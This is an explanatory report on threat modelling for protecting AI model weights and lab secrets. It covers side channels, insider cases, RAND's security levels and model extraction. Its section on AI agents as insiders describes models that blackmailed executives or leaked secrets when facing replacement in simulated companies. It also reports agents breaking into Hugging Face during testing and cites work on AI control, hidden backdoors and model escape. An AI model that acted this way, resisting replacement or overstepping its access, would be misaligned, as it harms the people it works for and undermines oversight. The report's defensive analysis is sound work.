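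Since the disclosure, several projects have started checking a server's location or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic.

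Physically guarding servers does not always protect their secrets either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors by exploiting flaws in the firmware and access controls rather than a side channel. An organisation that had accepted the exclusion of physical attacks because its servers were guarded could still have lost the secret that everything else depended on.

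### What leaks from AI systems

Language models leak information about their users' conversations more readily than they leak their weights. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it produces them. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or when it arrives.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal about the topic of conversations with 28 commercial models. They asked each model whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations from this traffic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%, perhaps because these companies send the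 answer in larger pieces.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. This estimate is optimistic, because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish such a low rate of false alarms. Even if none of those questions had triggered a false alarm, the true rate could be about one in 4,000. At that rate, the eavesdropper would flag two or three innocent conversations for every conversation about money laundering that took place, and would still miss most of the conversations about money laundering.

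Random padding, sending the pieces in batches and adding decoy traffic all made the attack less effective, but none of them stopped it completely.

Someone who controls the server can learn more. *OTRO* (2026) summarises TDXRay, an attack that reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, while all the machine's memory stayed encrypted. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for AMD's products.

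Recovering a model's weights is much harder. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who infers weights from a processor's power consumption, under the unrealistic assumption that the measurements contain no noise. They counted how many traces (recordings of single runs) the attacker would need to build a copy that performs as well as the original, and included AES, a standard encryption method, for comparison.

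| Target | Layers | Traces needed, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image-recognition network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grew exponentially with the number of layers. With realistic noise, the attacker needed more than ten million traces for the first layer alone. Exact copies are even harder to recover, and Qaiss and colleagues conclude that doing so under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge".

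Rounding explains part of the difficulty. A network repeatedly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. In the 16-bit format the researchers use as an example, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an attacker who sees only the total cannot tell which weight produced it. The data also varies less in the deeper layers because the network discards detail, so the attacker has less to compare.

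Other experiments have had partial success. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering a single weight from a few hundred power measurements. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept that detected, from a distance, weight-related radio emissions from a consumer graphics card running language models. It also notes that when a company adapts an open model, a common fine-tuning method changes only a small share of the weights, so a thief would need only those.

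None of these experiments produced the full weights of a large language model. That does not rule out other side channels, however. *CloakLM* (2026) distinguishes timing attacks, which reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size, from stronger attacks that do recover weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through leaks from encrypted memory. (An attacker can also recover part of a model by querying its public interface, but this uses the model's intended outputs.)

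Side channels work best on small secrets such as keys, and a thief who steals the right key might not need to extract the weights through the side channel. TEE.fail recovered an attestation key by observing a single signature. If an AI developer checks a rented server's attestation before sending it the weights, a dishonest operator with a stolen key could pass the check and receive the complete weights. Chuang and colleagues did not try this with model weights, but they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs without any protection.

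### Seldom worth the trouble, or seldom detected

Side channels are rare in documented intrusions. Mandiant found that intruders most often got in through software flaws, phishing and stolen credentials. No publicly confirmed intrusion appears to have used Spectre or Meltdown, although the affected processors were nearly everywhere.

One explanation is that intruders have easier options. CISA's red teams took over whole networks using old passwords and unpatched servers, and an intruder who can do that has little reason to take an interposer into a data centre. Many side channels also reveal too little to justify the effort, for example only the topic of a conversation or a handful of weights.

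The other explanation is that victims do not notice. Recording encrypted traffic leaves nothing on the victim's computers. Even the typewriter bugs, which were physical objects that sent out radio signals, stayed hidden for about eight years and were found only because another country had found a similar device. The Soviets and NSA used such methods and also thought them practical enough to guard against. The Soviets forbade their own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters, and NSA had an office for studying unintentional signals from equipment.

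The first explanation probably accounts for most ordinary crime. There is too little evidence to choose an explanation for espionage against a well-defended target, but some tests would help.

An organisation could take apart a random sample of its hardware and compare it with known good examples, as NSA did in 1984. If inspectors found nothing in 300 servers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% had been tampered with. This assumes they would have recognised a bug, which the inspectors of 1978 failed to do. A red team could test this assumption by secretly planting harmless devices in some of the servers. If the inspectors found only half of the devices, the upper limit on the share of tampered servers would rise from 1% to about 2%.

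Taking servers apart cannot reveal somebody who only listens through a side channel. To detect such an eavesdropper, an organisation could keep a decoy password on one closely monitored machine and use it nowhere else. If somebody tried the password and complete logs showed no ordinary access to it, the few remaining explanations would include a side channel, an insider, or an intruder who had tampered with the logs.

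If intruders avoid side channels only because other routes are easier, organisations that have closed those routes and inspect their hardware should find more cases over time. If their regular inspections kept finding no real tampering, and the inspectors reliably found devices planted to test them, it would be reasonable to conclude that tampering is rare.

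## Insiders: employees, contractors and AI agents

Most threat models have an entry for insiders, the people with legitimate access to what the organisation is protecting. Microsoft's list of 46 hypotheses about its stolen key also had one. But an entry marked "insider" gives a defender little more guidance than one marked "subvert software", because it doesn't show what the insider would do.

Attack graphs have a related problem, because an insider starts with the privileges that other intruders have to gain step by step. A graph of Google's network would have placed Linwei Ding, an engineer who stole the company's trade secrets, one step away from the documents he took, but it would have placed everyone else with the same access there too. A useful model of insider theft has to cover the later steps, in which the insider gets the data out and avoids attention.

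### What Linwei Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres for training AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the company's chips and the systems that link thousands of them. Prosecutors set out their allegations in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and The Wire China reported on the evidence at his trial in January 2026.

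From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors put the number at more than 500 files, and a year later they put it at more than 1,000. By the trial, they alleged that he had taken more than 14,000 pages and that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. The alleged trade secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train models, not the weights of any model.

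Ding was looking for other work at the time. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. The following year he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

### How the files passed the monitoring

Google's software for monitoring uploads from company devices relied on details such as the author's name and the internal folder a document came from. Ding copied text and screenshots from the original documents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

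Taking notes was also normal for Ding. He had kept them on his laptop since his first day, on subjects ranging from his work to a self-help book. His lawyers argued that he copied the documents to help him remember what he had done at Google.

The volume of data made the search harder. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate held for the whole period, Ding's 1,000 or so files were among roughly two billion events, or about one event in every two million. Even a filter that flagged one harmless event in 100,000 would have produced about 60 false alarms a day.

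### A badge in California and a laptop in China

Google had an alert called the "Impossible Location Signal". It was supposed to notify the security team if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another.

In December 2023, Ding was in China to raise money for Zhisuan. He had given his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it now and then so that he would appear to be at the office. Security cameras recorded her doing so on 4, 6 and 8 December. These scans created the conflict between badge and laptop that the alert was meant to detect, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it.

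Google did notice 66 files that Ding uploaded to a personal account that month. Some contained information about employees, so investigators worried that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and was sitting in a dark room. The investigator had the impression that he was not at the office, but the intern scanned Ding's badge that same day.

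Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had logs of his earlier uploads but searched them only three weeks later, after somebody outside the company told it about his presentation to investors in Beijing. In the meantime, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

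| Step | Google's safeguard | What went wrong | Kind of miss, judging by the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving documents to a personal account | Monitoring of uploads | Copying through notes removed the details that the software looked for | Step missing from a listed branch |
| Faking his presence | Alert for conflicting locations | Google did not flag the conflict | Listed but not acted on |
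| Hiding the earlier uploads | Logs of past activity | The investigator accepted a signed statement | Listed but not acted on |

Google has not published its threat model, so under the stricter rule used for the other cases, each row would be "not known from the public record". The safeguards suggest what somebody at Google had considered, but prosecutors had a reason to describe them favourably, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

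### The verdict and the appeals

In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

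The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The defence also disputed the value of what Ding took, arguing that much of it was already in Google's public patents and that a single document was worth as little as one piece of a puzzle (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anybody.

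The judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage said he had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). This matters for threat modelling because an analyst who pictured an insider as a foreign government's agent might have overlooked an engineer who wanted to start a company.

### Edward Snowden's ordinary duties

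Edward Snowden's job already involved moving documents, whereas Ding needed a trick to get them past the monitoring. In 2013, Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large number of secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents. He has disputed the committee's account, and the figure is not a count of what he gave to journalists.

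In *Officials: Edward Snowden's Leaks Were Masked By Job Duties*, Gjelten (2013) explained for NPR how Snowden had access to the documents he leaked. They were on an internal site where analysts could read and discuss them. Snowden was a system administrator whose job included moving especially sensitive documents to a safer place, so copying files would have looked like part of his work.

The US government already knew that people with access could leak on this scale. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. But *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (Hosenball, 2013) reports, citing unnamed officials, that the NSA had not yet installed newer anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the network there lacked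 the capacity to run it. If the officials were right, this case is best classified as "listed but not acted on".

After the leaks, the NSA said it would require two administrators to act together on sensitive systems. In an attack tree, this rule turns a single step into an AND node, because a dishonest administrator now needs a second who is dishonest or careless. The rule takes more staff time, but it does not depend on distinguishing a thief's copying from an honest administrator's.

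### Remote workers with stolen identities

Snowden and Ding were who they said they were. Since the spread of remote work, North Korea has placed thousands of people in computing jobs abroad under other people's names, mainly to earn money for its government. Part of the attack tree would look like this:

- Get an employee's access (OR)
  - Recruit or bribe somebody who already works there
  - Get hired (AND)
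    - Use a real person's identity
    - Pass the interviews
    - Have somebody in the right country receive the company's laptop and keep it online

Older advice on insiders mostly concerned a genuine employee who turns against the organisation, so it relied on background checks before hiring. These checks fail here because they examine the person whose identity the applicant has stolen, who may have a perfectly clean record. (Jia Tan similarly became an insider at XZ Utils under what was presumably a false name.)

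The last step in the tree relies on a "laptop farm", a house where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that the workers can control them from abroad. In July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran one in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. An alert for conflicting locations would not have caught these workers, because their laptops were in the United States.

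Most of these workers want a salary, but some also steal data. In June 2025, prosecutors said that somebody overseas had gained access, through one scheme, to files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

The State Department, the Treasury and the FBI had described the general method in May 2022, in *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers*, and listed warning signs for employers. Companies that hired such workers in 2024 could therefore have known about the route, but they almost never disclose whether their own threat models included it.

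KnowBe4, a security company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, unknowingly hired a North Korean impostor as a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Sjouwerman, its chief executive at the time, recounts in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024) that the new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The company's software raised an alarm, and staff cut off the laptop within about half an hour. This hire was unusually easy to catch, because a patient impostor would have done the job for months before trying anything malicious.

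### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Attack trees have included bribery since Schneier's example of a safe, but the person worth bribing may work for a supplier and earn much less than the owner. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had paid support agents outside the United States to copy customers' data. The agents had access because they needed it to answer customers' questions.

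The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals wanted it so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company not to publish the data. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It told the authorities in Maine that the theft affected 69,461 people and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to tricked customers.

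An attack graph of routes to the cryptocurrency itself would have shown none through a support agent. The thieves got around that protection by going through the customers. An analyst could have found this path by asking what a criminal could do with everything on a support agent's screen, but only if the graph included the customers.

Coinbase told its investors that in previous months its monitoring had detected some of the agents looking at data without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. Only the demand for money led it to conclude that the incidents belonged to one campaign. Google's investigator had likewise treated 66 uploads as a separate problem. In both companies, the monitoring correctly detected a problem, but staff underestimated its extent.

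### "Not in my organization"

Bunn and Sagan (2014), who study nuclear security, collected older insider cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. Their first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, a belief they call "not in my organization". They point out that insiders carried out or helped with the known thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material where the method is also known.

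One of Bunn and Sagan's cases is Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to anthrax despite serious warning signs about his mental health. Bunn and Sagan argue that colleagues and managers often explain such signs away, because they trust the person or because reporting a colleague has drawbacks.

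It is also unsafe to assume that staff follow security rules. Ding's intern told the court that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google required them to return to the office. A threat model that treated a badge record as proof of presence would have been wrong about many honest employees as well as Ding, and because the practice was common, his case looked normal.

The guide is a collection of failures, however, so it can't show how often organisations are wrong to trust their staff. In most organisations, the great majority of employees never steal, and treating them all as suspects could make some resentful enough to do so. Insider programmes have also had successes.

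In 2017, security staff at General Electric noticed that a turbine engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, had encrypted files on his work computer with a program the company did not use. They installed monitoring software, which in July 2018 recorded him hiding about 40 files inside a picture of a sunset and emailing it to himself. A jury later convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Zheng disguised the files better than Ding did, but the staff were monitoring his actions and did not rely on labels in the files.

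Other defences rely on people. In 2020, a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malware at the company's Nevada factory. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man. Amazon's head of security, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had turned away more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

These successes show that organisations can catch insiders, but not what share they catch. Amazon, for example, can count the applicants it rejected but not the ones it failed to recognise. Companies also publish few of their successes. The comparison with Google still suggests one improvement, which is for investigators who find a suspicious upload to search the uploader's earlier activity before closing the case.

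### AI agents with an employee's access

An AI agent is a language model that does tasks largely by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that writes software for a company may be able to read the company's source code, run programs and use internal accounts. The company has therefore willingly given it much of an employee's access.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) likened such agents to insiders. They placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read and send email. In some tests, the model learned that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's goals no longer matched the model's instructions. Models from all the developers sometimes blackmailed an executive or passed secrets to a competitor. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and they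 knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. The study therefore showed that this route was possible but did not measure how likely it was.

Some safeguards against human insiders work poorly for AI agents. A background check has no real equivalent, although developers can test a model before they use it. Requiring two administrators to act together works because two people seldom have the same reason to steal. Two copies of one model may well make the same harmful choice, so the second copy adds less protection than a second person would. But a company can record everything an agent does and limit its access much more strictly than an employee would tolerate.

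In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This raises the question of whether earlier threat models included attacks by a developer's own model on anyone except the developer.

Much of the detailed work before 2026 concerned harm to the developer or its users. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed that a model might deliberately work against its users, and tested ways to stop it from hiding a back door in the code it wrote for them. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) set out how an AI company could argue that an agent working inside it would not leak the company's sensitive information. Both papers draw the boundary around the organisation that runs the model.

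Broader documents had described a developer's own model as a danger to outsiders more than two years before the break-in. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues described a model that breaks out of its environment and supports itself, for instance through ransomware attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered models able to carry out a whole cyber attack when given a general goal, and mentioned unexpected outcomes as well as deliberate misuse.

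However, none of these documents seems to describe an agent attacking another company while its developer is testing it. Judging by these documents, the closest classification is a step missing from a listed branch. OpenAI's internal threat models for its tests are not public, so what the company anticipated is "not known from the public record".

A threat model normally starts with what its owner wants to protect, and a developer that starts there will treat its AI agents as a threat to its own code and secrets. To find the ways an agent could attack others, the analyst has to ask which outside systems it could reach and what it could do to them. The owners of those systems have no say in that analysis and can only model the agent as one more intruder from the internet. An attack graph can cover the intruder's path whether the intruder is a person or a program, provided that its rules include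 the steps the intruder takes.

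## What the record means for protecting model weights

Developers of frontier AI models can start from the public threat model written for them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The threat model covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but not source code, training data or model design.

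RAND focused on weights partly because a thief who has them needs little more than computing power to run the model without restrictions. Weights are also easier to guard than a lab's other secrets, because frontier models fill terabytes of storage and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors and five security levels

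The threat model lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that never became public. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the vectors against real systems.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
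| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Guessing an employee's password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Forging logins with a stolen secret key |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a key through a side channel |
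| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that holds the company's data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND also sorts attackers into five tiers by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers from tiers 1 to 3.

| Tier and level | Attackers | Some defences that the level adds |
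|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login factor; a log of who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, which even authorised staff cannot read directly |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
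| 5 | The same agencies in the handful of operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network or in tamper-proof devices |

To assign defences to levels, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), in a single operation against an average technology company with level 1 security. A defence went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the vector it blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for the bottom three tiers but higher for state agencies, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach level 5.

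The result is a catalogue, not an attack tree. A vector counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and the scores do not cover how an intruder might combine vectors. A developer would have to add the AND nodes to get complete attack paths, as they would for the published trees of open-source attacks.

### The earlier cases compared with the list

The table compares the list with the paths that intruders and researchers used in the cases above. "Named" means an entry or its description contains the same kind of step. "Broad category" means the step fits under a heading but the description doesn't mention it.

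| Case | Path or step | Closest entry | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish test; federal agency | Known flaw in unpatched software | Vulnerabilities for which a patch exists | Named |
| Federal agency | Accounts that partner organisations' networks accept | Expanding illegitimate access | Broad category |
| SolarWinds | Back door in a vendor's signed update | Services and equipment the organisation uses | Named, with the case as an example |
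| XZ Utils | Back door in open-source code | Code incorporated into the codebase | Named, with the case as an example |
| XZ Utils | Attacker becomes a maintainer | Code incorporated into the codebase | Broad category |
| Storm-0558 | Tokens forged with a stolen key | Access to secret material undermining a protocol | Named, with the case as an example elsewhere in the list |
| Storm-0558 | Enterprise mail accepts a consumer key | Code vulnerabilities in the access control system | Broad category |
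| Midnight Blizzard | Common passwords tried on an old test account | Password brute-forcing | Named |
| Moscow typewriters | Equipment tampered with on its way to the owner | Services and equipment the organisation uses | Broad category |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Processor leaks data between programs | Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities | Named, with the case as an example |
| North Korean workers | Adversary gets its own people hired | Candidate placement | Named, but without stolen identities |
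| Ding; Snowden | Employee copies files on their own initiative | Bribes and cooperation | Broad category |
| Ding | Copying text through a notes program to evade monitoring | None | Absent |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Bribing support agents | Bribes and cooperation | Named |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stealing a vendor's access to its customers' data | Vendors with access to information | Named |
| TEE.fail, 2025 (laboratory) | Physical attack on a protected processor | Penetration of physical hardware security | Named |
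| axios, 2026 | Malicious version of a popular package | Code incorporated into the codebase | Named |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Another developer's AI agents break in during a test | None for this kind of attacker | Absent |

The first 13 rows are a weak test of RAND's list, because RAND wrote it after most of those events and searched the record for examples. It would be surprising if it left out SolarWinds. Even so, the list names only seven of the 13 steps.

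Descriptions written after an attack can also be inaccurate. The attacker behind the XZ back door had become a maintainer and published the malicious releases, but RAND describes the back door as code that a maintainer had "unknowingly incorporated". A developer who relied on this description might check whether a package's maintainers are careful, but not how they became maintainers.

The last five rows are a fairer test, since those events became public after the list was published. The list names four of the five. Its entry on vendors explains that an organisation can lose data when intruders compromise a vendor on a completely separate network, as happened with Drift. RAND also asked developers to choose protected processors that withstand physical attacks, and warned that graphics processors did not yet offer this.

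However, four out of five is not a useful measure of recall, because the five events are well-known ones rather than a random sample, and some of the entries are very broad. "Code incorporated into the codebase" covers every possible malicious package, so a developer can learn from it that packages are a risk, but not which of several thousand to examine.

The Hugging Face break-in is absent because RAND describes its five tiers as people and organisations. The agents' individual steps may well fall under other entries, but a developer who goes through the tiers would not find its own AI agents among them.

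### Suppliers of AI developers

AI developers depend on the same packages and cloud services as other companies, and on specialised software that RAND considers less secure than the software most engineers are used to. In December 2022, somebody replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package that collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. In March 2024, researchers reported a campaign of attacks on Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use. The attackers could tamper with models, read sensitive data and use the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

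The Hugging Face break-in also fits this category, because Hugging Face is a vendor with access to information about any AI developer that stores models there. The category is the same whether the intruder is a criminal or a program under test.

None of the cases in the table is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024.

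### Getting the capability without the file

A rival may be able to work out a model's weights from its answers, without reaching the stored copy. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, its last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Suppose the internal list has 1,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each query could return 50,000 scores, but the scores can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores from somewhat more than 1,000 varied queries can use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to count those ways and so learn the length of the internal list. The same calculation gives the weights of the last layer, apart from a change of coordinates that the attacker cannot determine from the scores.

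*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this method to recover the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The paper estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries.

The attack extracted secrets through the normal public interface, but a language model cannot run from its last layer alone. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that limits on what the outputs reveal, rather than an oversight by researchers, have kept the method from reaching deeper layers. This is a reason to worry less about this method, though it does not rule out others. When RAND asked experts in 2024 about extracting weights through queries, their answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

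Distillation is probably the more practical threat. The attacker asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but may behave similarly enough to be useful. Ten million answers of 1,000 words each would be about 60 GB of plain text, or 6% the size of a one-terabyte model. The attacker would receive them as a customer, so guarding the weights file more closely would not prevent this.

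RAND lists both extraction and distillation. It recommends countering them by limiting how many queries each account can make and by adding up suspicious queries across accounts, because an attacker can spread queries over many fake accounts. Suspicious queries are hard to identify for the same reason Google found it hard to spot Ding's uploads, which is that legitimate activity can look much like theft. A business that sends many legitimate queries, for example, can look much like a distiller.

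A third alternative is to steal the knowledge of how to train such a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, and lists 44 attack vectors. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who learned two years' worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

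These techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that human intelligence gathering and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures made theft highly feasible even for amateurs. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Ding took text and screenshots about Google's training systems, which a defence designed to stop terabytes of weights from leaving would not have detected.

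### Using the model as a list of work

A threat model can serve as a list of things to fix, a ranking for deciding where to spend money, or proof that no attack path remains. The evidence supports some of these uses much more strongly than others.

RAND's threat model works well as a list of security tasks, including two that don't depend on predicting an unusual attack. Level 1 requires a second login factor for accounts with sensitive access, which the old test account in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion lacked. Level 2 gives a company 21 days to install security updates on its production systems, and the federal agency that CISA tested had left its server unpatched for three months.

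The weapon tests showed that a list of known risks helps only if somebody acts on it, and so did SolarWinds, if the SEC was right. RAND adds a register of such risks at level 3. Judging by these cases, each entry also needs a deadline and someone outside the responsible team to check the repair.

### Using it as a ranking

A ranking of the vectors is harder to justify, because most experts commented on only a minority of them. RAND calls the published scores a conceptual centre of opinion, not an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about attackers in the bottom three tiers, but disagreed much more about state agencies, side channels, supply chains, physical break-ins and human spies. The scores are therefore probably a fair guide to spending on defence against criminals, but a poor guide to spending on defence against the attackers that frontier developers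 have most reason to fear.

The scores also assume a victim with only basic security, so the ranking no longer applies once a developer has closed the easy routes. Cost estimates can mislead too. RAND points out that a state agency builds a tool once and uses it many times, so one more attack may cost it far less than the tool's market price.

Two of the cases show how a ranking can fail. Ranking by frequency would have put the XZ attackers' route near the bottom. RAND describes candidate placement as a much more costly method that suits capable states, but North Korea's fake workers show that the workers' salaries can cover its cost.

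The experts agreed more on which defences belonged at each level than on which ones helped most. This is another reason to trust the list more than its order. Companies still need some order to work in, and RAND's advice to finish the cheaper levels first is sensible. But RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each category can give attackers a separate way to reach the weights.

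### Using it as proof

None of the threat models examined here can be used to prove that every path is closed, and RAND does not claim otherwise for its own. RAND calls its list of attacks "not exhaustive" and expects some state agencies to have methods that no outside expert knows about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. Even at level 5, RAND's definition requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

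The experts disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. Completing every item at level 4 gives a developer no evidence that the list includes every route an attacker could take.

RAND partly allows for unknown routes by requiring two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer has to hold even if an intruder has defeated all the others, and testers treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. This is a much stricter test than multiplying small probabilities. But it is difficult to build eight layers that don't share something, such as an administrator, a supplier or an emergency key.

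### Why draw a threat model at all

Developers would still need threat modelling if they stopped listing attack routes and instead kept the weights in a place from which nothing can leave. Someone would have to establish what counts as leaving, who can change the rules and whether the barrier works.

For example, one expert told RAND that secret government networks meant to be isolated from the internet communicated with it unintentionally about 300 times a year. Many of these networks run automatic tests to detect such contact. An engineer who trusted the isolation without testing it would have "assumed away" these connections.

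Threat modelling has also had successes. Somebody had described most of the routes in the table above before the intrusion, or could have found them in a list like RAND's. If a developer closed those routes, a thief would have to use rarer methods, which take more time and skill and give the defenders more chances to notice. Without a written list, a developer usually relies on one in the head of whoever set up the system, which nobody else can check.

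### Controls that do not depend on the route

Some defences work against many routes at once, including ones nobody has listed, because they apply to steps that almost every thief of weights must take, such as reaching a copy and moving a large amount of data.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives intruders fewer targets. Researchers may keep a copy for an experiment, and training leaves behind checkpoints, which are versions saved along the way. At level 3, RAND allows only a small number of centrally managed locations and suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A company also has to know where its copies are to limit them, so RAND calls for regular searches at level 2.

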